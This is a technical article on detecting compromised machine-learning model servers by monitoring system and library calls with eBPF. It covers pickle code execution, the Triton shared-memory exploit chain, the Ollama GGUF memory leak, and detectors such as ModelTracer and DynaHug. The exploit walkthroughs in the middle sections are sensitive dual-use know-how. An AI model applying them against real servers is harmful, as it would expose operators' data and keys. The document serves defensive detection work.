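# Detecting compromised model-hosting processes with eBPF system-call and library-call monitoring

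## What a model-hosting process asks of the operating system, and how eBPF records it

A model-hosting process is a process that loads a machine learning model or runs it to answer requests. On Linux, it has to make a system call to read a file, connect to a network address or start a program. A system call is a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. An attacker who takes over the process also needs system calls to steal a key or fetch a second program, even if they got in by a new method, and these are often calls that serving a model does not need.

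eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) lets an administrator run small programs inside the Linux kernel whenever a chosen event occurs, for instance each time a process opens a file. Linux has had the facility since 2014. Its ancestor filtered network packets, hence the name, but Fournier, Afchain and Baubeau, in *Runtime Security Monitoring with eBPF*, describe how engineers have since turned it to detecting intrusions on whole machines.

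Host-based intrusion detection is much older than model serving. Some systems match activity against signatures of known attacks. Others build a profile, a description of the calls that a process is expected to make, and treat departures from it as suspicious. Profiles have often raised false alarms because ordinary software behaves in so many different ways. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) argue that models are easier to profile than most programs because their interactions with the host are narrow and predictable at each stage of their lifecycle. The case for monitoring their calls depends largely on that claim.

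### From a model file to a running service

Digregorio and colleagues divide the life of a model into phases. In the loading phase, a framework (a library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow) reads the model file from disk and rebuilds the model as an object in memory. In the inference phase, the model computes outputs from inputs, and its parameters stay fixed. The training phase, which changes the parameters, usually happens on different machines from those that serve users.

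Starting a server produces a burst of system calls. The dynamic linker, which brings shared libraries into the process, opens and maps dozens of files, and the Python interpreter opens many more as it imports modules. The framework then opens the model file and either reads it or maps it into memory. If the model will run on a GPU, a driver library opens device files (such as `/dev/nvidia0` on NVIDIA machines) and passes commands to the driver through `ioctl`, a catch-all system call for controlling devices. Finally, the server creates a network socket, binds it to a port and waits for connections. According to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), a single call to `torch.load()`, PyTorch's loading function, can generate thousands of system calls. These come from the framework's internals, GPU start-up, third-party packages and the dynamic linker, and nothing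 at the kernel level marks which ones the model file itself caused.

The service rarely stays a single process. PyTorch can start worker processes to load data, TensorFlow spreads its operations over pools of threads, and many web servers fork copies of themselves to share incoming requests. A monitor that watched only the process the administrator started would miss much of this work, as well as any shell that an attacker launched as a child process.

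A server makes fewer system calls during inference than during start-up, because multiplying matrices is arithmetic on memory that the process already holds and does not involve the kernel. Most of the activity consists of library calls, meaning calls to functions in shared code within the process. *PROFINFER* (Zou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) traces these calls in llama.cpp, an open-source inference engine written in C and C++. The llama.cpp function `llama_decode` runs over the prompt and then again for each new token (a word or piece of a word), and `ggml_compute_forward` carries out the individual operations on the CPU. Some library calls, such as the C library's function for opening files, always lead to a system call, but a matrix multiplication need not. Once loaded, the server spends its time receiving requests, computing, and sending answers, so a sudden `execve`, the system call that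 starts a program, stands out far more than it would during start-up.

### Why some model files can run code

Pickle is Python's standard way of saving objects to a file, and many model formats contain it. PyTorch's usual format, for example, is a ZIP archive with pickle data inside. A pickle file is in effect a short program for a simple interpreter built into Python, and its instructions can name a function and call it with given arguments. This lets Python restore objects of almost any class, but it also lets an attacker call `os.system` to run a shell command of their choice. The command runs while the file loads, before anyone has asked the model for a prediction. The attack doesn't depend on a bug, because running code is part of what pickle does by definition, as Digregorio and colleagues point out. Python's own documentation warns against loading untrusted files.

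Weight-only formats such as SafeTensors and GGUF hold far less. A SafeTensors file has a header that gives the name, data type, shape and position of each parameter array, followed by the parameter values. The file contains no instructions to call functions, so a correct loader has nothing to execute. An attacker could still craft a file that exploits a memory error in the loader. To use the weights, somebody must also supply the model's architecture, any custom layers and the code that prepares its inputs. Digregorio and colleagues object that weight-only sharing moves the problem of trust to those parts without removing it.

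Some formats fall between pickle and bare weights. They describe a model's structure and leave the framework to build it. Keras, a high-level framework, has one that its developers presented as safe. In early 2025, the vulnerability CVE-2025-1550 was found to let a crafted `.keras` file execute arbitrary code at load time, even in Keras's safe mode, by abusing how the framework looks up and creates a model's components. TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a graph of operations, and some legitimate operations read files or send data over the network. Ali and Case list `FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2` and `DebugIdentityV3` among those open to abuse. An attack built from such operations can be delayed until inference. A file's format is therefore a useful guide to its danger during loading but a weak one afterwards, which is a good reason to monitor the process in both phases.

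### What counts as compromise

Compromise here means that an attacker runs code, or gains unauthorised access to data, inside or through the model-hosting process. The attacker can do this with a malicious model file, or with a network request that triggers a flaw in the serving software. Digregorio and colleagues consider only model files, and assume an attacker who can create and distribute such a file but has no prior access to the machine. If the attack succeeds, the attacker gains the privileges of the user who runs the model. The attacker can therefore do more damage if the server runs as root or holds the keys to a company's cloud storage.

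A record of a process's calls cannot reveal an attack that changes only the model's predictions, and Digregorio and colleagues leave such attacks out of their threat model. Someone who tampers with training data may produce a model that misreads certain images or approves certain loan applications, but the process that hosts it still opens the same files, issues the same GPU commands and returns answers of the same form through the same socket. A process can also be compromised while its model classifies every image correctly, for example if code that came with the model copies the user's passwords. A SavedModel graph that reads a private file also counts as compromise, even though every instruction that runs belongs to TensorFlow.

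### One file open, from Python to the kernel

Suppose that a server working in the directory `/srv/models` runs the Python statement `open("llama/config.json")`. The Python interpreter, which is written in C, calls the function `open` in the C library. This library call stays within the process. The C library then puts the number of the system call `openat` (257 on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors) in one processor register and the arguments in others, and executes an instruction that switches the processor into the kernel. An example program in the Android KVM source code lists the arguments: a starting directory, a pointer to the file name, flags such as "read only", and a mode that matters only for new files.

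The kernel now copies the name, walks through the directories to the file, and checks whether the user may read it. Security modules can still deny access at the next step, a checkpoint of the Linux Security Module (LSM) framework. If none does, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small integer that the process uses in later reads. If any step fails, the kernel returns a negative error number.

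An eBPF program can attach to three kinds of points on this route. A tracepoint is a fixed place in the kernel, such as the entry or exit of a system call. A uprobe is a probe on a function in an ordinary program or library. An LSM hook is one of the security checkpoints. The program can get the process ID, thread ID and time at all three, but the rest of the record differs.

| | Tracepoints on `openat` | Uprobe on the C library's `open` | LSM hook `file_open` |
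|---|---|---|---|
| Moment | Entry to the system call, and again at exit | Entry to the function; a return probe covers its end | After the kernel has found the file and checked ordinary permissions |
| File | Pointer to the text `llama/config.json` | The same pointer | The kernel's own object for the file, which leads to the full path `/srv/models/llama/config.json` |
| Return value | File descriptor or exact error number | File descriptor or −1 | None yet, because the call is still in progress |
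| Can refuse the open | No | No | Yes |

A program can execute the system-call instruction without going through the C library, in which case the tracepoints record the call but the uprobe does not. The tracepoints also record failed calls. Malicious code that looks for credential files in a dozen likely places will produce a series of "no such file" errors, and none of those attempts reaches `file_open`. However, the name in a tracepoint record is only the text that the program passed. Fournier and colleagues give the example of `./../../shadow`, which refers to the system's password file or something harmless, depending on the process's working directory. They add that Linux has rarer system calls that can open a file, so a monitor at this level has to cover each of them, whereas the LSM hook runs whichever call is used.

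To set a uprobe, the administrator names a program or library and an offset within it. Dronamraju's *Uprobe-tracer*, part of the kernel's documentation, uses the example of `zfree`, a function in the command shell zsh. The function has the address 0x446420 in a program that starts at 0x400000, so the offset is 0x46420. Each resulting record gives the program's name and ID, the processor on which it ran, the time, the address, and any registers the administrator asked for. Uprobes are useful for monitoring model serving because they can record calls to functions that never reach the kernel. Zou and colleagues placed one on `ggml_compute_forward` and read from its arguments the type of each operation and the dimensions of the arrays it worked on, which no system call carries.

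Kernel developers do not promise to keep tracepoints the same between versions, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*. System-call tracepoints are less likely to change than most other parts of the kernel, because changing a system call would break ordinary programs, and Fournier and colleagues knew of no case in which that had happened.

LSM hooks have accepted eBPF programs since Linux 5.7, according to the newsletter How Tech. Besides `file_open`, they include `bprm_check_security`, which runs when a new program starts, and `socket_connect`, which runs when a process attempts an outgoing connection. Only privileged users can attach eBPF programs to these hooks. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* gives an example for `file_mprotect`, which runs when a process requests a change to the permissions on a region of its memory. The eBPF program checks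 whether the region is in the heap, the area from which a program allocates memory as it runs. If it is, the eBPF program returns the error "operation not permitted", and the kernel abandons the request. The eBPF program could instead allow the request and record it for later audit.

### How an event becomes a record

An eBPF program runs inside the kernel, where an ordinary programming error can crash the machine. Fournier and colleagues regard that danger as the major problem with kernel modules, the older way of adding code to Linux. To guard against it, a part of the kernel called the verifier analyses each eBPF program before it may run. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* explains that the verifier first checks the program's structure and rejects, for example, code with unreachable instructions. It then simulates the possible paths through the program step by step, tracking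 what every register may contain: nothing yet, a number within a known range, or a pointer of a known kind. It rejects a program that reads a register before writing to it, treats a plain number as an address, or reads beyond the end of its own working memory. Early versions rejected every loop, but later kernels accept loops that the verifier can show will end.

These checks leave little room for complex analysis in the kernel. An eBPF program has 512 bytes of stack (working memory), while a Linux file path may take up 4,096 bytes. The verifier also rejects a program if it has not finished checking it after a million instructions. Monitors therefore tend to do as little as possible in the kernel. Ali and Case's system packs the raw arguments of each call into a fixed-size record, which an ordinary program then interprets.

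An eBPF program keeps data from one event to the next in a BPF map, a table in kernel memory that it shares with ordinary programs. Recording a file open requires a map because the name is available at the entry tracepoint but the result only at the exit. The IO Visor project's tool opensnoop uses the usual solution. At entry, its eBPF program stores the flags and the pointer to the name in a map under the current thread's ID. At exit, it looks up that ID, copies the text of the name, adds the return value, sends the record and deletes the entry. It waits until the exit to copy the name because an eBPF program of this kind cannot make the kernel fetch a page of memory from disk. By then the kernel has read the name itself, so the page is normally in memory.

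Maps also carry instructions the other way, from the monitoring program to the kernel. Fournier and colleagues found that the most noticeable load on a host came from the number of events sent out of the kernel and the work of handling them there, so it pays to discard irrelevant events early. Opensnoop can restrict itself to one process, one thread or one user. A model server with workers needs a filter that follows the whole process tree, and a map can hold the list of its members:

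```
watched:  process ID -> yes           (a map; starts with the server's ID)
pending:  thread ID  -> name, flags   (a map)
lost:     a counter                   (a map)
events:   the event buffer

when a process creates a child process:
    if watched contains the parent:
        add the child to watched

when a process ends:
    remove it from watched

at entry to openat(directory, name, flags, mode):
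    if watched contains the current process:
        pending[current thread] = name, flags

at exit from openat(result):
    saved = pending[current thread]
    if saved is empty: stop
    delete pending[current thread]
    space = reserve a record in events
    if space is empty:
        add 1 to lost
        stop
    fill space with: time, process ID, thread ID,
        text at saved.name, saved.flags, result
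    submit space
```

The kernel reports the creation of a child before the child runs its first instruction, so the list is up to date before the child's first system call. A grandchild is added in the same way and stays on the list even if the process that started it has ended. The monitoring program has to find workers that already exist when monitoring begins and add them to the map itself. The two tests for "empty" handle real cases, such as a call that was already under way when the monitor started. The verifier would also reject the program without them, because a lookup or a reservation may return no valid pointer.

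The event buffer is the queue through which records reach the monitoring program. Opensnoop uses the older kind, the perf buffer, which keeps a separate queue for each processor. When a worker forks on one processor and its child starts a program on another, the two records can arrive in the wrong order, which may cause errors in a detector that looks for sequences of calls. Linux 5.8 introduced a replacement, the ring buffer, which Nakryiko describes in *BPF ring buffer*. It is a single queue that all processors share, and it delivers records in the order in which eBPF programs reserved space for them. If no space remains, the reservation fails and the eBPF program continues without waiting, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer*. A full buffer therefore never stalls the server, but the record of that call is lost. Zou and colleagues warn that losses from the ring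 buffer go unreported, so the example keeps its own count.

### ptrace and seccomp

Linux offered ways to watch and restrict system calls long before eBPF. The tracing tool strace relies on ptrace, an interface through which one process, the tracer, observes and controls another. According to the Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)*, the traced thread stops when it enters a system call, so the tracer can read the arguments, and stops again when it exits, so the tracer can read the return value. The tracer can also follow every child process and read the thread's memory to get file names. Because it can alter memory and registers too, it can block a system call by changing the call's number to −1 before letting the thread continue, which makes the kernel skip the call.

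ptrace thus yields much the same record as a pair of tracepoints, and more control. The price is two halts for each system call, with a switch to the tracer and back each time. During a `torch.load()` that makes thousands of calls, the halts add up. Fournier and colleagues thought the performance drawback so obvious that they barely discussed the interface. Ali and Case raise a second objection, that the traced process can detect ptrace, whereas they describe eBPF programs as invisible to it. On Linux a process need only read its own status file to learn whether it has a tracer, and malicious code that finds one can simply behave itself.

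Seccomp restricts the system calls a process can make. The process, or the software that launches it, installs a filter that the kernel runs at each system call. The filter is a program in the older, simpler form of BPF. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, it receives the call's number, the raw values of its arguments and a little other data. It can allow the call, allow it and log it, return an error, hand the decision to another program, or kill the process. Child processes inherit the filter, so a process cannot escape it by starting a new one.

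A seccomp filter cannot follow pointers, so for `openat` it can test the flags but not the file name, which it has only as an address in memory. This restriction avoids a race in which another thread in the same process changes the name after the filter checks it and before the kernel uses it. Tracepoint programs that read names at entry are vulnerable to that race. The restriction also means that seccomp suits only rules about kinds of call. If a server never needs to start another program once it is running, a filter can forbid `execve` outright, and a pickle file that tries to open a shell will get an error. But a filter cannot let the server read `config.json` while blocking it from reading a private key, because both requests arrive as the same call number with a pointer to some text. An eBPF program at the `file_open` hook can tell the two files apart and block access to the key.

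## Two attacks on inference servers and the traces they leave: Triton and Ollama

In 2025 and 2026, researchers disclosed two ways for strangers to compromise an inference server, the program that answers requests to a model over a network. Both attacks work by sending requests to the server, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to download a malicious model, but they look very different when monitored from the kernel. The attack on NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server uses a chain of bugs and ends with the attacker running code on the machine. The attack on Ollama, a language-model server, uses a flaw called CVE-2026-7482 to copy private data out of the server's memory without running any of the attacker's code, and nearly every system call involved is one that Ollama also makes in ordinary use.

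### The Triton chain

Triton serves models from many frameworks by passing each request to a backend, a component that runs one kind of model. The security company Wiz discovered the vulnerability chain in the Python backend and described it in *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*. This backend runs models written in Python, but several other backends also rely on it, so a server may be using it even if its administrator configured the model for a different one.

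The Python backend has a C++ core, which handles incoming requests, and a separate "stub" process, which loads and runs the model's code. The two exchange data through a named region of shared memory, which appears as a file in `/dev/shm`. Any process with the right permissions can open the region if it knows the name. Triton gives the region a long random name, and the design relied on keeping that name secret from outsiders.

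The attack began with a very large, crafted request that made the backend fail. Triton then returned an error message that included the full name of the backend's private shared memory region. The attacker next abused a feature that let a client on the same machine register its own shared memory region. Triton would read inputs from that region and write outputs to it, which avoided sending large arrays over the network. Triton did not check whether a registered region belonged to the client, so it accepted the name of the backend's private region. A remote attacker could not open files on the server, but could now read and change the private region's contents by sending inference requests that used it for input or output.

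The region also holds the structures that the core and the stub use to pass messages, and some of these structures contain pointers to other memory. Wiz says an attacker could use them to run code, either by corrupting the pointers to reach memory outside the region or by forging messages for the server to process. The company withheld the details of how to achieve code execution. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) supports the claim that it is possible. This advisory, from the organisation that runs the Pwn2Own hacking contest, describes a crafted internal message that makes Triton write past the end of a buffer. An attacker can combine this flaw with others to execute code as root, the most privileged user.

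Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA patched its three flaws, CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334, on 4 August. All three affect versions before 25.07, according to BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover*. The first is an out-of-bounds write, which INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates 8.1 out of 10 for severity in *CVE-2025-23319* (2025). The shared memory remained a weak point after the patch. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for September describes another flaw that lets an attacker who identifies the Python backend's shared memory region corrupt memory and possibly crash the server. This appears to be the flaw that AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists as CVE-2025-23329, fixed in version 25.08.

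### Which stages of the Triton attack reach the kernel

Wiz's report contains no system-call trace. The calls to expect are an inference from Triton's design and from the way Linux handles shared memory.

The oversized request arrives through a socket like any other. Wiz quotes an error about a failure to enlarge the shared memory pool, so the server may also make a failed `ftruncate` call, which changes a file's size, before it sends a short reply. A legitimate client that submits a large batch of images can cause the same events, because containers often have a low limit on shared memory. The text of the reply would reveal the attack, but a simple tracepoint record of a send contains only the address and length of the data. A monitor could also copy the data, with some overhead, but the copy would be unreadable if the server encrypts its replies before passing them to the kernel.

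Registering the private region should leave the best early clue. To use a named region, the server has to open it, ordinarily with `openat` on a path in `/dev/shm`, and map it into memory with `mmap`. Wiz's example name begins with `triton_python_backend_shm_region_`, so a monitor can recognise these regions by name. It is normal for the core and the stub to open one when a Python model starts, but another open by the main server process an hour later, with no model loading and no stub restarting, would be hard to explain. A rule for this case would do little to detect other attacks, and a monitor that discards events in `/dev/shm` to save work would miss this one.

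Once the server has mapped the region, reading and writing it are ordinary memory accesses, which do not involve the kernel. Only the network traffic involves the kernel, and it looks like normal inference traffic. Inference requests pass through the region, so the attacker may already be able to read other users' data, which would be a compromise even before any of the attacker's code runs.

Corrupting the message structures also happens in memory. The core and the stub probably wake each other with `futex`, a system call for waiting until a value in memory changes. Forged messages might cause some extra calls, but these would not stand out on a busy server. A failed attempt may be easier to notice than a successful one, because a bad pointer often leads to an invalid address and the kernel then kills the process. Several crashes of the stub in a short time, each soon after a request from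 the same client, deserve investigation.

Once an attacker controls the server, the calls they make depend on their goal. Wiz lists four outcomes: stealing models, intercepting data, altering the model's responses, and attacking other systems on the network. To attack other systems, the attacker has to connect to them, and will often start a shell to do so. To steal a model, the attacker can read files that the server reads anyway, so the transfer is more suspicious than the reading. Altering responses may require no new calls, because injected code can change the numbers in memory before the server sends them through its usual socket. Call monitoring is therefore much better suited to catching an attacker who uses the server to attack other systems than one who only alters its responses.

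It also matters which process the attacker controls. The stub runs whatever Python code the model's author wrote, which may legitimately open files or contact a database, while the C++ core has a narrower job. A single profile for both would have to allow the core to do everything the stub needs to do, so some of the clearest signs of compromise in the core would go undetected.

### The Ollama leak

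Cyera, the data-security company that found CVE-2026-7482, describes Ollama in its report *Bleeding Llama* (2026) as the standard way to run open models on one's own hardware, with more than 100 million downloads of its container image. A client can upload a model file to Ollama, then have Ollama create a model from it and push the result to a registry, a server that stores models for others to download. These requests require no password.

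While creating a model, Ollama can quantize it, which means converting its parameters to a different numerical precision, usually to make the model smaller and faster. The header of a GGUF file gives the dimensions of each parameter array, and Ollama multiplies them to find how many numbers to convert. It did not check that the file contained that many. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 array takes up about 2 MB at two bytes per element. If the file supplied only a few kilobytes, the conversion code would read past the end of the buffer into adjacent heap memory. Ollama is written mainly in Go, which normally stops a program that reads out of bounds, but this code used a Go package that bypasses the check.

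Ollama then saved the converted numbers as a new model file, with the stray memory inside. The attacker could have Ollama push that model to a server they controlled and recover the original bytes there. The whole attack took three requests. In Cyera's demonstration, three users were chatting with Llama 3.1 during the attack. The stolen file contained their prompts, system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) and environment variables, in which administrators often keep API keys. Cyera calls this a leak of the entire process memory, but a single read covers only what lies beyond the buffer, so what the attacker recovers probably varies between attempts.

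MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists versions before 0.17.1 as affected and rates the severity at 9.1. The corrected code compares each array's declared position and size with the length of the file before reading the array. Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026, and Ollama's developers shared their fix on 25 February, but the flaw had no CVE number until 28 April. For those two months after the fix, tools that check installed software against the catalogue could not flag the flaw. Cyera warned during that time that users would not know the update was urgent.

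CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), published on 22 April, describes CVE-2026-5757, which Jeremy Brown found with the help of AI. This may be the same bug that Cyera describes under a different CVE number. Both descriptions involve an element count that Ollama uses without checking, and in both the leaked data leaves the server through a push. However, the CERT note also mentions writing to the heap, which Cyera does not. CERT could not reach Ollama's developers and listed no patch. An administrator therefore can't be certain from these documents that version 0.17.1 fixes both CVEs.

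### Which stages of the Ollama attack reach the kernel

Cyera explains the attack through its requests and Ollama's source code, so the system calls are again inferred. During the upload, Ollama receives data from a socket and writes it to a file stored with its models. When it creates the new model, it opens the uploaded file, reads it, and writes another. Converting any uploaded model produces these calls, so they are suspicious only on a server whose users never upload models, such as one where an administrator installs the models in advance.

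The leak produces no distinctive call, because the bytes beyond the buffer already belong to the process and the processor reads them like any others. The stolen data pass through the kernel shortly afterwards, in the `write` calls that save the new model, but those calls have the usual form and the file is in the usual place. A monitor that ignores the contents therefore has little evidence of the leak.

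Comparing file sizes might help detect the attack. Cyera's demonstration file declared a million elements but contained only a fraction of them, so the model that Ollama wrote must have been far larger than the upload. Quantization normally makes a file smaller, but converting 16-bit numbers to 32-bit ones legitimately doubles its size. A rule would therefore have to flag only growth beyond that, and it would have to link the file that Ollama read with the file that it wrote. An attacker could evade the rule by adding enough real data to the upload. A uprobe on the conversion function could record the number of elements requested, much as Zou and colleagues read array dimensions from llama.cpp, but the monitor would also need the amount of data in the file. The process will also crash if the read reaches an address that it has not mapped. MITRE's entry rates the potential effect on availability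 as high.

The push is the first stage that should stand out. Ollama has to look up the destination, create a socket, call `connect` and send the file. The `connect` call gives the kernel the destination's network address, which a monitor can compare with those the server has used before. The monitor can also check the direction of the traffic. A server that only downloads models receives a lot of data from registries and sends them little, whereas a push sends a large file over a connection the server opened. Such uploads are routine, however, on a server whose team publishes its own models.

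By the time `connect` appears, the secrets are already in the file. Sending a few megabytes can take less than a second, so an alert will usually arrive too late to stop the theft, but the administrator will still know to replace the exposed keys. For anyone who cannot upgrade, MITRE's entry recommends restricting outgoing connections, which would keep the stolen data on the server. It also recommends a proxy that requires authentication for the create and push requests. The proxy would receive all three requests in plain form, so its log would be better evidence of this attack than a list of system calls.

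### Exposure and evidence of exploitation

Estimates of how many Ollama servers are open to the internet vary widely. Cyera gives about 300,000. A scan by the research group SentinelLABS and the company Censys found 175,000 hosts, according to OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries*. An article on longform.social put the number at 25,000 to 30,000 on 11 May 2026, and the security company Rapid7 examined 7,675 on 10 November. The counts differ in date and method, and none measures how many servers still run a vulnerable version.

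The sources also disagree on why the servers are exposed. Cyera writes that Ollama accepts connections from every network by default. According to MITRE's entry, Ollama accepts only local connections by default, but administrators commonly change this. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, cites Ollama's documentation for the local default, but adds that the documentation's example Docker command opens the port to other machines. Many people may therefore have exposed a server without meaning to.

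The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of either flaw when it assessed the main Triton flaw on 6 August 2025 (GCVE, *CVE-2025-23319*, 2025) and the Ollama flaw on 4 May 2026. It made both assessments within days of publication, so they are little evidence of whether attackers exploited the flaws later. By 10 May, people were already publishing demonstration exploits for the Ollama flaw, according to *Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026), a post written by Suiche's AI agent.

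Attackers are interested in the same interface. Cornelißen reports that Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it examined, or 54.8%. On 1,817 of them, the list of models included some that the server had fetched from a bare IP address. Such a fetch shows whoever runs that address that the server accepts commands from strangers and can make outbound connections. Another 55 servers listed entries with encoded paths to files such as `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps password hashes. These entries resemble attempts to use an older flaw, CVE-2024-37032, but don't show that anyone obtained the files. Rapid7 did not know which versions the servers ran, and did not connect its findings to CVE-2026-7482.

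*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that imitated Ollama and two other products. Over four weeks from late October 2026, they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. In about 40 requests, the sender named a system file, often one like `/etc/shadow`, as the source for a new model. Other requests told the server to contact outside services that exist only to confirm that such a connection works. Three senders tried to scan the internal network through the function that downloads models. Only 0.7% of the requests tampered with models or administrative functions, while more than three quarters were for lists of models or version numbers.

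None of this shows that anyone has used CVE-2026-7482 against a real victim, but the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no one has. An intruder can delete the extra model afterwards, and a server that does not log its outgoing connections would then retain almost no trace of the theft.

### Six signs and their benign causes

An attacker who runs code in a server, as in the Triton chain, is likely to cause at least one of six kinds of event that an eBPF program can record. A model server can also produce each kind during normal operation.

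| Sign | Calls that reveal it | What an attacker gains | Benign cause in a model server |
|---|---|---|---|
| New child process | `clone`, `execve` | A separate program to steal data or mine cryptocurrency | Triton starts a stub for a Python model; PyTorch starts workers to load data |
| Shell | `execve` of `/bin/sh` or `/bin/bash` | A convenient way to run further commands | A launch script sets up a Python environment before starting a worker |
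| Credential-file read | `openat` on a cloud key, an access token or `/etc/shadow` | Access to other systems | The server reads a cloud key to download a model from private storage |
| Write to a library path | `openat` with write access, `rename` | Code that runs again at the next start | Python saves compiled copies of modules when it first imports them |
| Unfamiliar destination | `connect`, `sendto` | A way to send out data or receive commands | A registry's download servers change address; Ollama passes a request to a cloud model |
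| Executable memory mapping | `mmap` or `mprotect` with execute permission | Memory from which to run injected machine code | The dynamic linker maps a shared library; a just-in-time compiler generates code for a model |

Some of the benign causes are very common. Cornelißen reports that 79% of the open Ollama servers listed at least one cloud model, which runs on Ollama's own machines, so an outgoing connection in response to a request may be normal on many of these servers. A server also loads dozens of shared libraries at start-up, and each produces an executable mapping. The details of the call help distinguish these ordinary mappings, which are backed by known library files, from memory that is both writable and executable and belongs to no file. Such memory is rarer, though some just-in-time compilers use it.

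Timing also separates many of the benign cases from the suspicious ones, since stubs, launch scripts, compiled Python modules and library mappings mostly appear during start-up or model loading. Ollama loads a model when a request needs it, and administrators can tell Triton to load one while others are already serving users, so relaxing the monitor's rules only for the first five minutes would miss later loads. The monitor has to recognise each new load, perhaps by detecting when a model file is opened, and an attacker who can trigger a load can also choose when the rules are relaxed.

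The process that made the call also matters. A shell that starts under a launch script, sets some variables and is replaced by a Python worker is normal. If Triton's C++ core starts a shell while answering requests, and the shell then connects to an unknown address, the combination is alarming even though each event has an entry in the table's last column.

An attacker can read a credential file without running any foreign code. Visitors to the decoy servers wanted Ollama itself to open `/etc/shadow` and treat it as a model. On a server with a flaw that allowed this, the only sign would be an `openat` call from the legitimate process. Exploiting CVE-2026-7482 can expose keys from environment variables without opening a credential file, starting a process, changing a library or using new executable memory. Of the six signs, an administrator should expect to see only the unfamiliar destination.

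## Deciding which calls are abnormal: ModelTracer, DynaHug and RE-MOAT

Healthy model servers start processes, read keys and open connections, so a monitor that reported every such call would overwhelm its users with false alarms. It needs a rule for deciding which calls are abnormal. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues proposed an early and influential one in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), which used the order of a program's normal system calls as its profile. They reasoned that most of a program's code never changes, so its calls should follow one another in familiar ways, while an intruder's code would probably produce combinations that the program never does.

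To build a profile, Forrest and colleagues recorded which calls came one, two or three places after each call. In one of their examples, the normal trace is `open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`. If a new trace has `open` instead of `mmap` in fourth place, four of its pairs are missing from the profile, including `read` followed two places later by `open`. Eight calls form 18 such pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

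Their main test was on sendmail, a mail server. They sent it 112 varied messages, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. The resulting profile had about 1,500 entries, and almost nothing new appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Using windows of six calls, they measured mismatch rates of 0.3% to 4.2% during successful attacks on sendmail and a printing program. A harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, had a rate of 1.8%. Any threshold low enough to catch the weakest attack would also have flagged the loop. The method also ignores arguments, so it treats opening a queued message and opening the password file as the same call.

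Rules like this can run on eBPF. *Host-Based Anomaly Detection with Extended BPF* (Findlay, 2020) describes a system that stores each program's profile of call pairs in a BPF map. Each pair has eight bits, one for each distance at which the second call might follow the first. An eBPF program sets the bits during training and checks them afterwards.

ModelTracer, DynaHug and RE-MOAT each load a machine learning model file in a container, record the system calls and decide whether the file is malicious. They record the calls with strace or ptrace, but eBPF programs can also supply the call names, counts and arguments that their rules depend on.

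### ModelTracer: a denylist of calls

In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) built a tracer to find out how many models on Hugging Face, the most popular model-sharing site, were deliberately malicious. Later papers call it ModelTracer. It records Python function calls through the interpreter's tracing facility and system calls through strace. It then searches both records for calls on a denylist: the system calls `socket`, `connect`, `execve` and `chmod`, and Python's `exec` and `eval`, which run text as code. A single match flags the file, and a person then examines the trace.

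ModelTracer flagged 86 of 12,973 files, and 14 of those 86 were malicious. Nine of the 14 connected to an outside machine and gave it a shell. Three opened a web browser, one listed the files in a directory, and one printed "pwnd!", so some of their makers were probably just experimenting. The other 72 files were harmless. In each case, the process had created a socket, bound it to the loopback address, `::1`, and closed it. A machine uses this address to connect to itself, so no other machine could have reached the socket.

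Digregorio and colleagues later traced an alarm of this kind to its source. Loading the model made Python import a Hugging Face library, which imported further packages, and one of those ran a short network probe. The probe was probably checking whether the machine supported IPv6, since binding to `::1` fails on a machine that doesn't. The model file had only required the library, but ModelTracer flagged it because it records imports during the load and its rule checks only call names. A rule that ignored sockets bound to `::1` would have removed all 72 false alarms and still caught the nine backdoors, which all called `connect`.

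The number of such alarms seems to depend on how the test machine is set up. In *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026) ran ModelTracer on 2,025 harmless models and got no false alarms, although Casey and colleagues' rate would predict about 11. However, they also print the trace of one harmless model that triggered ModelTracer through the same loopback socket. One possible explanation for the lower count is that the package had usually been imported before recording began.

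A denylist also misses any attack that avoids the calls on it. In the same test, ModelTracer caught 1,760 of 2,025 malicious models. Casey and colleagues checked for misses in their own study by examining 383 randomly chosen models by hand, and found no malicious ones. But a sample of that size would contain none about one time in twenty even if 0.8% of all the files were malicious. That would be roughly 100 files, several times the number that ModelTracer found.

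### DynaHug: a classifier trained on harmless models

DynaHug, which Nambiar and colleagues published in April 2026, learns how often harmless models make each call and flags models that depart from that pattern, rather than using a list of forbidden calls. The training models come from Hugging Face, where each model has a task label. Nambiar and colleagues took the 2,000 most-liked PyTorch models for each of three tasks: text generation, text classification and feature extraction (turning text into numbers for other programs to use). They left out files that Hugging Face's scanners marked as unsafe, and trained a separate classifier for each task.

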